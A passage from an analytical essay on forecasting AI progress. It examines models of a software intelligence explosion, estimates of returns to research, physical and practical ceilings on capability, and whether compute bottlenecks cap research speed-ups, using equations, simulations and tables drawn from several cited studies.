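Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI software. They let S stand for the level of software, and count any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Software then improves at the rate

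dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

- R is research effort, and a is a constant.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, it brings them only 1.5 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of software cuts the percentage growth that the same effort achieves by about 16%.

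Research effort, R, combines thinking with computing power for experiments. Leaving out constants, R = L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour, C is compute and α (alpha) is the weight of labour. Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour, so L is proportional to S.

If compute is held fixed, a doubling of software also doubles labour, which multiplies the pace of improvement by 2^(λα). But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β, which turns this factor into 2^(p(1/r − 1)). If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, producing a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration with compute held fixed. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling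 takes longer than the last.

The returns to research, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input therefore gives an estimate of r. Other writers use r differently. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, for instance, it is the baseline pace of research, so a value above 1 has no special meaning there.

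The estimate of r depends heavily on the field. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for how long AI software took to double in efficiency. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months. For language models it halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14, and for language translation every 4 to 6 months. If, for illustration, research input doubled every ten months, an efficiency doubling time of 16 months would give an r of about 0.6, and one of 4 months would give 2.5. The true spread is harder to work out because the number of researchers grew at a different rate in each field. Eth and Davidson judge that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

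If r stays above 1, successive doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord finds that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. He also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

### How much depends on r

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better. The table illustrates how long they take with compute fixed, as a multiple of the first doubling's duration. Except in the last two columns, it assumes that researchers lose nothing by working in parallel and that progress depends only on their labour, so p is 1. The last two columns use Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3 for p, which allows for duplicated work and the role of experiments.

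| r | Ten doublings, p = 1 | Ten doublings, p = 0.3 | 24 doublings, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 0.4 | About 18,000 | 59 | About 4,900 |

The three values of r are the top, middle and bottom of the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible. With p at 1, ten doublings take about 7,000 times as long at the bottom value as at the top. With p at 0.3, they take only 11 times as long, but 24 doublings take about 700 times as long. Uncertainty about r therefore matters most for the largest jumps, which make up the tail.

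Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would at first make progress eight times as fast. The first doubling would then take about 11 days. If r stayed constant, 24 doublings would take about two and a half months at an r of 3.6, six months at 1.2, and 150 years at 0.4. At the recent pace, 24 doublings would take six years. Because they credit half of all recent AI progress to software and half to growing compute, those six years of software progress equal three years of AI progress overall.

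Their middle value of 1.2 for r comes from one measurement and five adjustments. Computer vision has the best data, and there efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden then changed the figure as follows:

1. They doubled it to 2.8, because a developer can spend a gain in training efficiency on a more capable model.
2. They raised it to 4, to count improvements that developers make after initial training.
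3. They lowered it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
4. They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes possible.
5. They lowered it to 1.2, because they expect returns to worsen before full automation arrives.

Several of these steps are judgements that could change the conclusion. Without the first adjustment, r is about 0.6 and there is no explosion. Without the last, r is 1.7. As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimated r from the efficiency of running models, ignoring gains in capability, and got 1 to 2, but this estimate leaves out the three downward adjustments.

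### From uncertain inputs to a probability

Since nobody knows the inputs, Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each input from a range, runs the equation, and repeats this many times. The share of runs with a given result serves as the probability of that result.

The simulation starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900.

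| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A 900-fold increase in labour speeds up progress only about eightfold because researchers duplicate work and need to run experiments. With the median inputs, the equation gives 15, since 30 times as many researchers make progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers who estimated the overall speed-up directly gave answers from 2 to 20, which Davidson and Houlden convert to about ten for software alone. They chose eight as their middle value because weaker AI systems may already have found the easy improvements by then.

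The last input limits how good software can get. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount until r reaches zero at the limit. A run that starts with an r of 1.2 therefore stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance to the limit, while one that starts at 3.6 accelerates for about 70% of it.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
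| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden would trust at most one significant figure of these results. The percentages apply only if full automation happens, so the forecaster must multiply them by the chance that it does. Suppose she puts a 1% chance on full automation at the start of next year, and counts three years of progress as 45 ECI points. This route alone then gives a 0.57% chance of a gain above 45 points, slightly more than the 0.5% she had assigned to all routes together. For ten years of progress, or 150 points, it gives 0.18%, while her original curve, extended at the same rate, gives about 0.00003%.

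So even a small chance of full automation can account for nearly all of the far tail. The conversion into ECI points is crude because it extends a straight line far beyond any score a model has reached. But the conclusion would hold even with a large error, since the two estimates for 150 points differ by a factor of about 6,000.

The simulation holds compute fixed, which makes it conservative, but it might be too aggressive in starting with a sudden switch to full automation. In a variant that phases automation in over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. For this variant, Davidson and Houlden also raised the middle value of r to 1.7 and moved the limit further away, reasoning that a simulation that starts earlier has more easy improvements left. These changes to the inputs probably account for most of the increase.

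### When AI does only part of the research

Frontier developers have not fully automated research, so the more immediate question is whether partial automation could already sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard equation lets quantity substitute for quality. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

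His model splits research into tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks depend on one another.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks and compute is unlimited. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well some tasks can substitute for others, research runs at most 5.9 times as fast as with humans alone, because people still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370 times. Greater capability without greater efficiency is limited by compute instead. If a company's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and it employs 1,000 people, automating every task gives it the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers, and only greater efficiency can raise that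 limit.

Each quantity has its own r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the yearly growth in research staff. In natural-log units, these are 0.92 and 0.86 (factors of about 2.5 and 2.4 a year), which gives a ratio of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do every task that takes people less than eight hours and none that take longer. He then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After subtracting the part of the horizon's growth that came from extra compute, he gets a capability ratio of 3.45.

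Like the earlier ECI illustration, the 60% figure depends on a tail estimated from very few cases. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times took longer than four hours, the threshold he chose. A one-hour threshold would lower the figure to about 30%, but the capability ratio would still be about 1.4, so this weakness probably matters less than it first appears.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of his six inputs:

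| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He warns that the 49% is not a probability, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from the past. He puts more weight on which input matters most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

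The model omits compute for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck and would then make the 49% too high. It also never reaches full automation, and it counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency. If superhuman judgement has other advantages, leaving them out would make the 49% too low.

### The case that the loop is too weak

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the feedback from AI progress to AI research is currently too weak to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the extent to which more capable AI raises research effort, and the extent to which better algorithms raise capability. The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. On the ECI, this requires each extra point to make AI research at least 15% more productive.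 They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since the launch of coding agents.

A simplified example, using round numbers rather than the economists' inputs, shows where a threshold like 15% comes from. Suppose that the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, that better algorithms supply eight of those points, and that research effort has to triple each year to deliver them. Effort then has to grow by about 15% for each of those eight points, since 1.147 to the eighth power is about 3. If outside inputs stopped growing, progress could keep its pace only if each point by itself made research about 15% more productive.

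Fourteen points would make research about 3.3 times as productive if each point raised productivity by 9%, and about 7 times as productive if each raised it by 15%. That gap is large, but the estimates behind the conclusion could easily be off by as much. In the example, if algorithms had supplied 14 points instead of eight, the threshold would fall to about 8% a point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it.

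In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose." They are least certain about the link from AI capability to the rate of algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The nine economists' paper also reports that the 9% has been rising.

Published estimates conflict on nearly every input. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models to tenfold for all the techniques a developer uses. Staff numbers at frontier developers have grown two- to threefold a year, but not all staff do research, and the figure leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The economists found no data on the share of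 research spending that goes to running AI researchers.

Sceptics can also question whether higher scores make AI much better at research. Naam found that agents' horizons on real research tasks were far shorter than their benchmark results implied. This makes the loop weaker than benchmarks suggest only if the gap is widening, because a constant gap would leave the growth rate of the real horizon unchanged.

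A rapid acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 1,000 times as efficient cuts the total compute by slightly less than half, and after that progress depends on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI might speed up research on algorithms without becoming much better at most other work, in which case effective compute would jump much more than broad capability.

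Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that the threshold has been passed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold based on the ratio of the feedback's strength to the rate at which research gets harder. In his basic model, more money, researchers or compute speeds up progress without changing that ratio. A loop that has only just passed the threshold may also accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. METR's finding that AI progress has roughly doubled in pace is consistent with being on either side of the threshold.

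Burtsev also shows how estimates made inside one company could fail to predict an explosion. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.6, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each company's advances also help the other with a strength of 0.5, through published research or shared tools, their combined ratio is 1.1, which is above the threshold.

### How the choice of distribution makes or removes a tail

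Davidson and Houlden used a log-uniform distribution for r, which makes the true value as likely to lie between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. People often use this distribution when they know a quantity only to within a factor of a few. The table compares it with a uniform distribution, which gives intervals of equal width the same probability, and a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The log-normal distribution here has a median of 1.2 and 90% of its probability between 0.4 and 3.6.

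| Chance that r exceeds | Log-uniform | Uniform | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 81% | 61% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 22% |
| 3 | 8% | 19% | 9% |
| 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

The first row is close to the 57% chance of three years' progress in one, which suggests that the headline result mostly reflects the assumption about r. A uniform distribution over the same range raises the chance of acceleration from 58% to 81%, so it is less neutral than it looks. The log-normal barely changes the original 58%, and it includes the values of r above 3.6 that the other two distributions exclude.

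Those high values of r would matter less for speed than the table suggests. Even with an infinite r and p at 0.3, ten doublings would take 4.7 times as long as the first one alone, compared with 5.6 times at an r of 3.6. High values would matter more for the size of the jump, because a run with a higher r keeps accelerating until it is closer to the limit.

Combining conflicting studies into one average can also remove part of the distribution. Tadepalli had four estimates of yearly efficiency growth (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 in logarithmic units). He gave half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others, which produced an average of 0.92, and spread a single log-normal curve around it. The lowest estimate alone would give an efficiency ratio of about 0.1, which means a loop ten times too weak.

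The forecaster could instead suppose that one of the four studies is right and draw from each in proportion to its weight. A rough recalculation for this text compares the two approaches:

| Efficiency ratio | One curve around the average | One study is right |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 8% | 13% |
| Above 1 | 56% | 57% |
| Below 0.2 | Less than 0.01% | 16% |

Keeping the studies separate in a mixture barely changes the chance of passing the threshold, but it makes both extremes more likely. The single curve practically rules out the sceptical view that the loop is five to ten times too weak, while the mixture gives that view about a one-in-six chance of being right. The four studies measure different things, including the price of running models and the compute needed to train them, so a mixture isn't clearly correct either. However, it shows the disagreement between the studies, which the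 average hides.

Both simulations also draw most inputs independently. Davidson and Houlden say that ten years of progress in one year requires a limit more than ten OOMs away and returns that stay high until software gets close to it. If each condition had a 30% chance, the chance of both would be 9% if they were independent, but could be as high as 30% if the same facts about AI made both true.

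The last source of tail mass is the assumed range for how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden cap this range at 16 years of progress, so their simulation gives zero probability to a jump of 20 years. That zero follows from the assumed limit on software, and a forecaster can keep it only if she can defend the limit. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't run 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works, but they say that assuming smooth trends makes the model underestimate both tails.

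## Can a ceiling on capability be defended?

Davidson and Houlden assumed a level ceiling in their simulation, a 16-year limit on software improvement. Some ceiling must exist, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and on any given test one of those programs does at least as well as all the others. A forecaster needs to know how far below that best program today's systems are.

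### Forethought's estimate, step by step

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organisation labels a rough note, estimates by how many orders of magnitude effective compute could still grow. It adds up the possible growth from better software, better chips and more chips, and leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

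The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic) over a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, based on a step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If such a model were as capable as a person, it would have learned 100,000 times less efficiently, so software could improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.

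The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, they must share ideas through language, and evolution is a blind search. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that if brains and AI models have the same best balance between computation and training data, a brain would learn best from about 10,000 times as much data as a lifetime supplies. Davidson and Houlden estimate a total gain beyond the brain of 4 to 10 OOMs, based partly on guesses by people with relevant expertise. Adding the first 5 OOMs gives 9 to 15, and Forethought uses the midpoint of 12.

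Physics limits the energy efficiency of chips. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) gives this minimum as about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules near room temperature, so one joule allows roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 erasures to allow for a few more in the intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10¹³ that chips managed in 2025.

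The chip estimate measures operations per joule, so the production estimate measures joules. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 OOMs. Capturing all the energy the sun emits would add another 9 OOMs.

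The totals are 12 orders of magnitude for software alone, 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips powered from Earth, and 32 with all the sun's energy. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, ordinary progress would reach the software ceiling in 12 years and the highest ceiling in 32.

### Changing one assumption at a time

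Each row of this illustration changes a single assumption and keeps the rest of Forethought's rounded figures. All entries are OOMs.

| Assumption | Software alone | With better chips | With more chips on Earth | With all solar energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate | 12 | 18 | 23 | 32 |
| Chip and production figures not rounded down | 12 | 18.5 | 24 | 33 |
| GPT-6 takes 10²⁷ operations, not 10²⁹ | 10 | 16 | 21 | 30 |
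| Software can match the brain but not beat it | 5 | 11 | 16 | 25 |
| Chips stay within the current paradigm | 12 | 14 | 19 | 28 |
| An operation erases 1,000 bits, not 10 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 30 |
| AI's share of electricity grows tenfold, not 100-fold | 12 | 18 | 22 | 31 |
| Reversible computing works | 12 | Above 18 | Above 23 | Above 32 |

The last row covers computers that avoid erasing information. Landauer's limit applies only to irreversible operations, so these computers could pass it, and the estimate would then have no known limit for chips.

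Software is the weakest part of the estimate. The guess about how far software can outdo the brain spans six OOMs, and no physical law sets either end of that range. In the row that removes this gain, every total is 7 lower.

Running chips colder helps less than the formula suggests, because the heat has to be pumped out. At 30 kelvin, each erasure releases a tenth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, so the same computing energy allows ten times as many erasures. But an ideal refrigerator working between those temperatures leaves only a tenth of the facility's power for computing, which cancels the gain exactly. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) accounts for cooling in its version of the limit.

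Landauer's limit also covers only arithmetic, and a program's speed can also be limited by how fast the chip moves data. If a chip can do 100 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, a program that needs 10 operations per byte runs at a tenth of the chip's top speed, and arithmetic ten times as efficient would not speed it up. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits of this kind as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

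### Ceilings below the physical ones

An acceleration could stop well short of these limits. Ord lists six ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, and just below it is the most intelligence that the available resources can support. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. The other four could lie much lower:

- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Epoch AI's estimate, which Forethought uses, gives the current type of chip about a 200-fold improvement, roughly 4 OOMs short of Landauer's limit.
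- The best possible neural network may get much less out of a given amount of compute than some other kind of program would.
- Training data may be missing for some skills, especially those that people cannot put into words or that depend on local context.
- Progress may stall because of some limitation in the AI system that started the process.

Ord points out that the standard equations don't allow progress to stall, because diminishing returns in a power-law model slow progress but never stop it. He adds a damping term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels all growth. This might happen if AI systems become too large or complex to improve.

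A smooth growth trend is weak evidence about whether a ceiling is near, because a damping term would barely show in past data. In its simplest form, which produces an S-shaped curve, the term slows growth in proportion to how much of the ceiling the system has reached. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and stands at 1% of its ceiling. Growth is then only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling, which is too small a difference for forecasters to detect, yet effective compute reaches half the ceiling two years later.

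Genewein and colleagues describe a different kind of limit, on what any system can achieve in the world, however intelligent it is. Some systems are unpredictable because nobody can measure their state precisely enough. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings make the errors about 1,000 times larger. Organisms, economies and societies are also too complex to simulate accurately, so an AI system would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Building things takes time and energy, and some mathematical problems have no procedure that solves every case.

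These limits are real, but they rarely rule out anything specific. No computer will ever search every possible game of chess, so a superintelligent system will not play provably perfect chess, but programs that use good approximations already play extremely well. Genewein and colleagues conclude that such limits "may be quite vacuous" for predicting capabilities. For many problems, the only way to learn how well a low-compute approximation can perform may be to find it and run it.

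The one ceiling with a mathematical proof has the same defect. The theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, favours simpler ones, and plans accordingly. No agent can expect to do better on average across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. But no computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it ever more closely, but the straightforward ones need rapidly growing compute for each modest improvement.

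### From effective compute to capability

Even a reliable ceiling on effective compute would not give a ceiling on capability. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* links the two with a conversion factor, the most capability a system can gain per bit it irreversibly processes. Physical limits constrain capability only through this factor, and nobody knows its value. Genewein and colleagues say that steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear or exponential growth in capability, or anything in between.

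The rate at which compute converts into capability can matter far more than the physical limit on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the next OOM of effective compute adds 15 ECI points. If every later OOM adds as much, a ceiling of 12 OOMs allows a gain of 180 points and a ceiling of 32 allows 480. If each OOM instead adds 20% less than the one before, 12 OOMs give about 70 points, 32 give just under 75, and no amount of compute gives more than 75. The dispute over Landauer's limit and solar power then changes the capability ceiling by only about 5 points.

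The conversion could also fail in the other direction. If AI made 30 years of progress in one year, Davidson and Houlden would expect the cause to be a major change in how AI works that needs little extra effective compute. Without that change, they say, so much progress in a year would take about 30 OOMs of efficiency gains. A ceiling on effective compute would not prevent such a change.

It is easy to defend the claim that capability has a maximum, but not the claim that anyone knows a maximum relevant to the next few years. Forethought's lowest total is 12 years of ordinary progress, or about 180 ECI points. The forecaster's table ended at a gain of 45 points, or three years of progress, with a 0.5% chance of more. If her curve continues at the same rate, the chance of a gain above 180 points is about 1 in 50 million, so cutting off the curve there would change none of the probabilities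 she would report.

### What a distant ceiling is good for

A ceiling does help with models whose answers run to infinity. In the research equation with constant returns of 1.2, fixed compute and no losses from working in parallel, infinitely many doublings of software take 9.2 times as long as the first. With a ceiling at 12 OOMs, software stops improving after about 40 doublings, which take 9.1 times as long as the first. The ceiling makes the result finite but hardly changes when the acceleration ends.

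A ceiling also makes infinite averages finite. The forecaster's tail looked exponential when measured in ECI points, but in time horizons it looked so heavy that its average was infinite. This illustration cuts off her curve at each of Forethought's four totals, converting at 15 ECI points per OOM.

| Ceiling | Largest possible ECI gain | Average factor by which the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| 12 OOMs | 180 points | About 2,600 |
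| 18 OOMs | 270 points | About 170,000 |
| 23 OOMs | 345 points | About 5 million |
| 32 OOMs | 480 points | About 3 billion |

Every average is finite, but each mostly reflects the ceiling. Her median is an eightfold increase in all four cases. World population is an agreed cap on the deaths in a war, so the corrected average is meaningful there. The ceiling on capability is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so she should report quantiles instead of an average.

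MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a ceiling could also help estimate where progress will stop. If someone thinks a software acceleration is equally likely to level off at any doubling below the ceiling, the expected number of doublings is half the maximum. With 40 possible doublings, that is 20, or 6 OOMs. As in Holschneider and colleagues' work on earthquakes, the assumed limit then determines the answer. Raising the software ceiling from 12 OOMs to 15 would raise the expected gain to 7.5 OOMs without any new evidence.

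For the next decade, constraints that will bind sooner are more informative than physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before it meets limits on power and other inputs, probably within ten years. That is 4 orders of magnitude, whereas Forethought estimates 11 for chips and Earth-based production. The 10,000-fold limit applies only to hardware, so a forecaster can use it to cut off the part of her tail that comes from building more data centres but not the part that comes from software.

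### The case for a much lower ceiling

A sceptic could argue for a ceiling based on the brain's efficiency. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain can perform up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that its computing and communication use only 1.26 times the power that Landauer's limit requires. At that rate, a brain would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 30 years, not 10²⁴. GPT-6, at Forethought's assumed 10²⁹, would then be only about 17 times less efficient than a person. If software also could not beat the brain, it could improve by at most 1.2 OOMs, or roughly 18 ECI points at the usual rate. That ceiling would rule out the forecaster's jump of 30 points from software alone.

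Both steps are doubtful. The figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ is an estimated maximum rate, about 6,000 times the average rate implied by 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. The figure of 1.26 depends on every operation erasing 128 bits. With Forethought's figure of 10 bits, the brain would use about 16 times the minimum power. A limit on computation per watt also doesn't cap total computation, since a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as more than 300 million brains use for computing and communication.

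A stronger argument for a low ceiling is that today's models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They think it highly unlikely that a modern model trained on just as much text, but only text containing the science known before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity. On this view, models score well on benchmarks because they are mastering knowledge that people can already define and check, and their progress could slow sharply as they reach the limits of that knowledge.

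AI-driven improvement could also stall once the systems outgrow the tests that guide it, because no one knows how to build a general test for abilities beyond those of people.

The main reply is that a ceiling on a single system need not apply to many systems working together. If effective compute keeps growing, developers could run millions of human-level systems at high speed, copy what one learns to the others, and divide large problems among them. Genewein and colleagues think such groups might far exceed any human organisation even if no member were a genius. They leave open which problems can be divided this way, and if one system cannot form a new concept, more copies of it may not either. Some of the missing data could come from simulation and practice, as it did for AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against itself. Self-play worked there because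 the rules of a game determine who won, so AlphaZero is weaker evidence for fields without a clear way to score results.

Recent mathematics doesn't settle the matter. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-written proofs of open problems and faster algorithms for matrix multiplication. These results are new, but people can state them in existing concepts and check them, so they are compatible with the abstraction barrier. However, the proposed 30-kelvin limit on superconductors and the ceiling implied by a sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons, both described earlier, failed soon after researchers had reason to believe in them.

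It is more sensible to give a low ceiling a probability than to cut off the tail. Suppose the forecaster's 2% chance of a gain above 30 points assumes no low ceiling, and she then decides there is a 30% chance of a ceiling that makes such a gain impossible. Her estimate falls to 1.4%. To reduce her 0.5% chance of a gain above 45 points tenfold, she would have to be 90% sure of the ceiling, and neither the abstraction barrier nor the estimates of the brain's computing power justify that much confidence.

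## Can a speed limit on capability gain be defended?

A speed limit on capability gain could help a forecaster whose question covers one year, even if nobody knows where progress will end. A ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away does not help her. If capability could never rise faster than three times its usual pace, she could cut off her table at 45 ECI points and drop the last 0.5%. People who expect such a limit usually argue that AI research needs scarce compute, that each generation of AI takes time to produce the next, or that chips and power supplies take time to build.

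### How fixed compute could cap research

AI research requires both thinking and experiments, and experiments run on chips. If AI systems supplied unlimited thinking but the stock of chips stayed the same, research might run short of experiments. Whether that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists infer it from how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company raises its compute per researcher by about 41% if its elasticity is 0.5, doubles it if its elasticity is 1, and quadruples it if its elasticity is 2.

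The usual formula for total research input is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute and L is research labour, both as multiples of today's amounts. γ is the weight of compute and σ is the elasticity. Today K, L and F all equal 1. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed, F then rises towards a cap of (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)). If γ is 0.5, the cap is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or above, there is no cap.

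The table gives research input as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed. Compute has half the weight except in the last column.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour | Unlimited labour, compute weight two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 16 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 7.5 | 512 | 38 |
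| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No cap | No cap |

The last column matters because compute's weight may well be more than half. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its weight, which would put compute near two-thirds. The caps also apply to research input, and progress may rise less than proportionally with that input. If duplicated work means that quadrupling the input only doubles the pace of progress, a 16-fold cap on input limits the speedup to fourfold.

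We can learn very little about the cap from small changes in labour. Doubling labour raises research input by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. Yet adding more labour can at most double research input if the elasticity is 0.5, while there is no limit if it is 1.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates from the wider economy imply caps of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a cap of about five. Forethought argues that these figures fit AI research badly, for several reasons:

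- They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude.
- They count additional workers and ignore smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would run six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one.
- Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods, because companies find ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might find them in days.
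- Progress needs only one route that avoids large experiments, such as better software around existing models.

Forethought considers a cap below ten times today's pace implausible and thinks the true cap is probably above 30 times. This is a judgement based on reasoning about what abundant AI labour could do and on conversations with researchers. Forethought also puts a 10% to 40% chance on effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. At 15 ECI points for each factor of ten, 100,000-fold growth would be a gain of 75 points.

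### Why data from AI companies give two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They tested how research compute per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute.

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute has been estimated in two ways. The first treats raw compute as the input to research and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute would impose no cap. The second treats the input as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing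 without extra experiments, so progress is capped at today's pace.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose wages double over some years, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and companies come to use 100 times as much research compute per researcher. Labour is now 20 times as expensive relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution is therefore log 100 / log 20, or about 1.5, which suggests that companies replaced labour with compute very readily.

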